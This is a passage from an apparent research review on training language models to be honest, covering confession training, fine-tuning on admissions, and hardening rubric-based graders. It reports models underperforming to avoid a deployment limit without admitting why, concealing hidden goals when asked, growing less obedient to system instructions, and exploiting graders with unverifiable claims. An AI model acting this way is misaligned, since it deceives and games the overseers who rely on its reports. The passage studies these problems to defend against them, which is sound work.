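Barak and colleagues later compared reports before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly turned expressions of doubt into clear admissions. Results got worse on one test, where the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Such a report leaves out the motive, which a reader needs to distinguish deception from error.

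They also point out that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. And a confession comes after the answer, so it doesn't prevent anything.

### Practice at admitting errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried a simpler method. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the assistant answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true, while in the other it gives a false answer and then admits it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers.

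The tests were very different from the training. In one, the model acted as a tutor with secret instructions to obtain the user's email address. When asked whether it had a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned model's answers almost perfectly distinguished the copies that had a hidden goal from those that didn't (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

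The model still pursued the hidden goal about as often as before. It also became less obedient in general. When system instructions conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model. It may therefore seem more honest partly because it is more willing to ignore an instruction to keep a secret. The hidden goals were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model may find it much harder to describe a habit it acquired in training, like the physics student's boasting.

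Another experiment shows why the model's beliefs matter. Li and colleagues found difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one copy to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, and another to say that it was true, which was wrong but matched its belief. The first copy lost most of the improvement in honesty about hidden goals, while the second kept much of it. Apparently, practice in reporting what the model believed carried over to other situations more than practice in saying correct things about its answers.

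### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The table is a rough guide to how each remedy affects each kind of problem. It is inferred from these experiments, since nobody has tested all the combinations.

| Actual cause | Calibration reward | Evidence required | Rewarded admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Works if there is an answer key | Corrects mistakes the grader can see | Miss most mistakes |
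| Indifference | Adds an honest number but may not change the claim | Makes empty claims stop paying | May help, by prompting a check |
| Intent to mislead | Improves only what the grader can check | Moves false claims to where nobody checks | Work while admitting pays better than denying |

Treating intentional deception as miscalibration is probably the most dangerous mistake, because the remedy would appear to work. A deceptive model has a strong incentive to report accurate confidence on questions with an answer key. Calibration error would fall, and the developer might then trust the model more on questions without a key, where it could still mislead people. More accurate credences could also help it choose false claims that are unlikely to be caught.

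Treating honest errors as deception can lead a developer to underestimate how often a model is wrong. Suppose two models each make 100 false claims, and after training each confesses to 95% of the claims it knows are false and 5% of the rest. If the first knows that 90 of its claims are false, it will confess to about 86. If the second knows that only 10 are false, it will confess to about 14. A developer who judged the models by counting confessions would think the second was much better, although both made the same number of false claims.

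Giving the second model the missing information, or a better way to check its work, would make more sense than training it on corrected reports until it admitted that the other 86 claims were false. It believes those claims, so the training would teach it to call false what it thinks is true. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would do little for its honesty elsewhere.

If a model is indifferent to the truth, treating it as miscalibrated may leave its text unchanged. Damani and colleagues' reward applies to the answer and the confidence score beside it, but not to how confidently the answer is worded. The physics student could write that it had covered the full derivation and add that its confidence was 20%, which would help only readers who saw the number.

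Treating indifference as intentional deception is less harmful. The developer may waste time looking for a plan to deceive and, finding none, wrongly conclude that nothing needs fixing. Asking the model to confess could still help, because it may prompt the model to check, perhaps for the first time, whether it derived its answer.

The reverse mistake, missing real deception, leaves more risk. A grader that requires evidence makes it harder for false claims to pass during training, whatever the model intends. But a model that means to mislead its grader has a reason to look for claims the grader can't check, so a drop in detected falsehoods wouldn't show whether the model had stopped misleading the grader or switched to those claims.

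If the behavior is classified as functional deception, the remedy is to stop rewarding it, which doesn't require knowing what the model believes or wants. For example, a developer could discover that a judge gives credit for derivations based on a sentence claiming them, and change the judge. But the trained model would keep its habit until further training removed it. Inoculation prompting may limit how far such a habit spreads, but it doesn't make the model's claims true.

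### Remedies that don't depend on the diagnosis

Requiring evidence is worthwhile in every case, provided the rubric also gives credit for saying what is missing. The requirement corrects an honestly mistaken model, gives an indifferent one a reason to do the work, and takes away a deceptive one's easiest opportunities. For the physics student, the rubric could give most of the credit for the derivation, some for stating clearly that a step is missing, and none for claiming that the derivation is complete. The partial credit has to be small enough that a model that could do the derivation gains nothing by giving up.

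The rubric also needs some items that check for faults, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' criterion that the answer "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". Constraints of this kind made up only 5.0% of the weight in their rubrics.

Developers can look for weaknesses in a grader before training starts. Fan and Yoon's deletion test takes little effort and shows whether a grader gives credit for content or only for the appearance of it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also repair the rubric. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia.

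The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Models trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Revising the rubrics this way doesn't require a theory of why a model would exploit them, but it does require a judge that can recognize the bad answer as bad, so it won't find faults that the judge also misses.

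A grader for AI agents described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives no credit for an agent's own account of what it did. If the evidence can't settle a criterion, the grader withholds credit, marks the criterion as faulty and explains why. Someone can then correct the rubric before a model learns in training to invent the evidence.

Separate confessions are also worth collecting under any diagnosis, because they can reveal faults that the main grader missed. But a confession that lists no faults shouldn't increase trust in the answer, since an honestly mistaken model and a successful liar would both write one.
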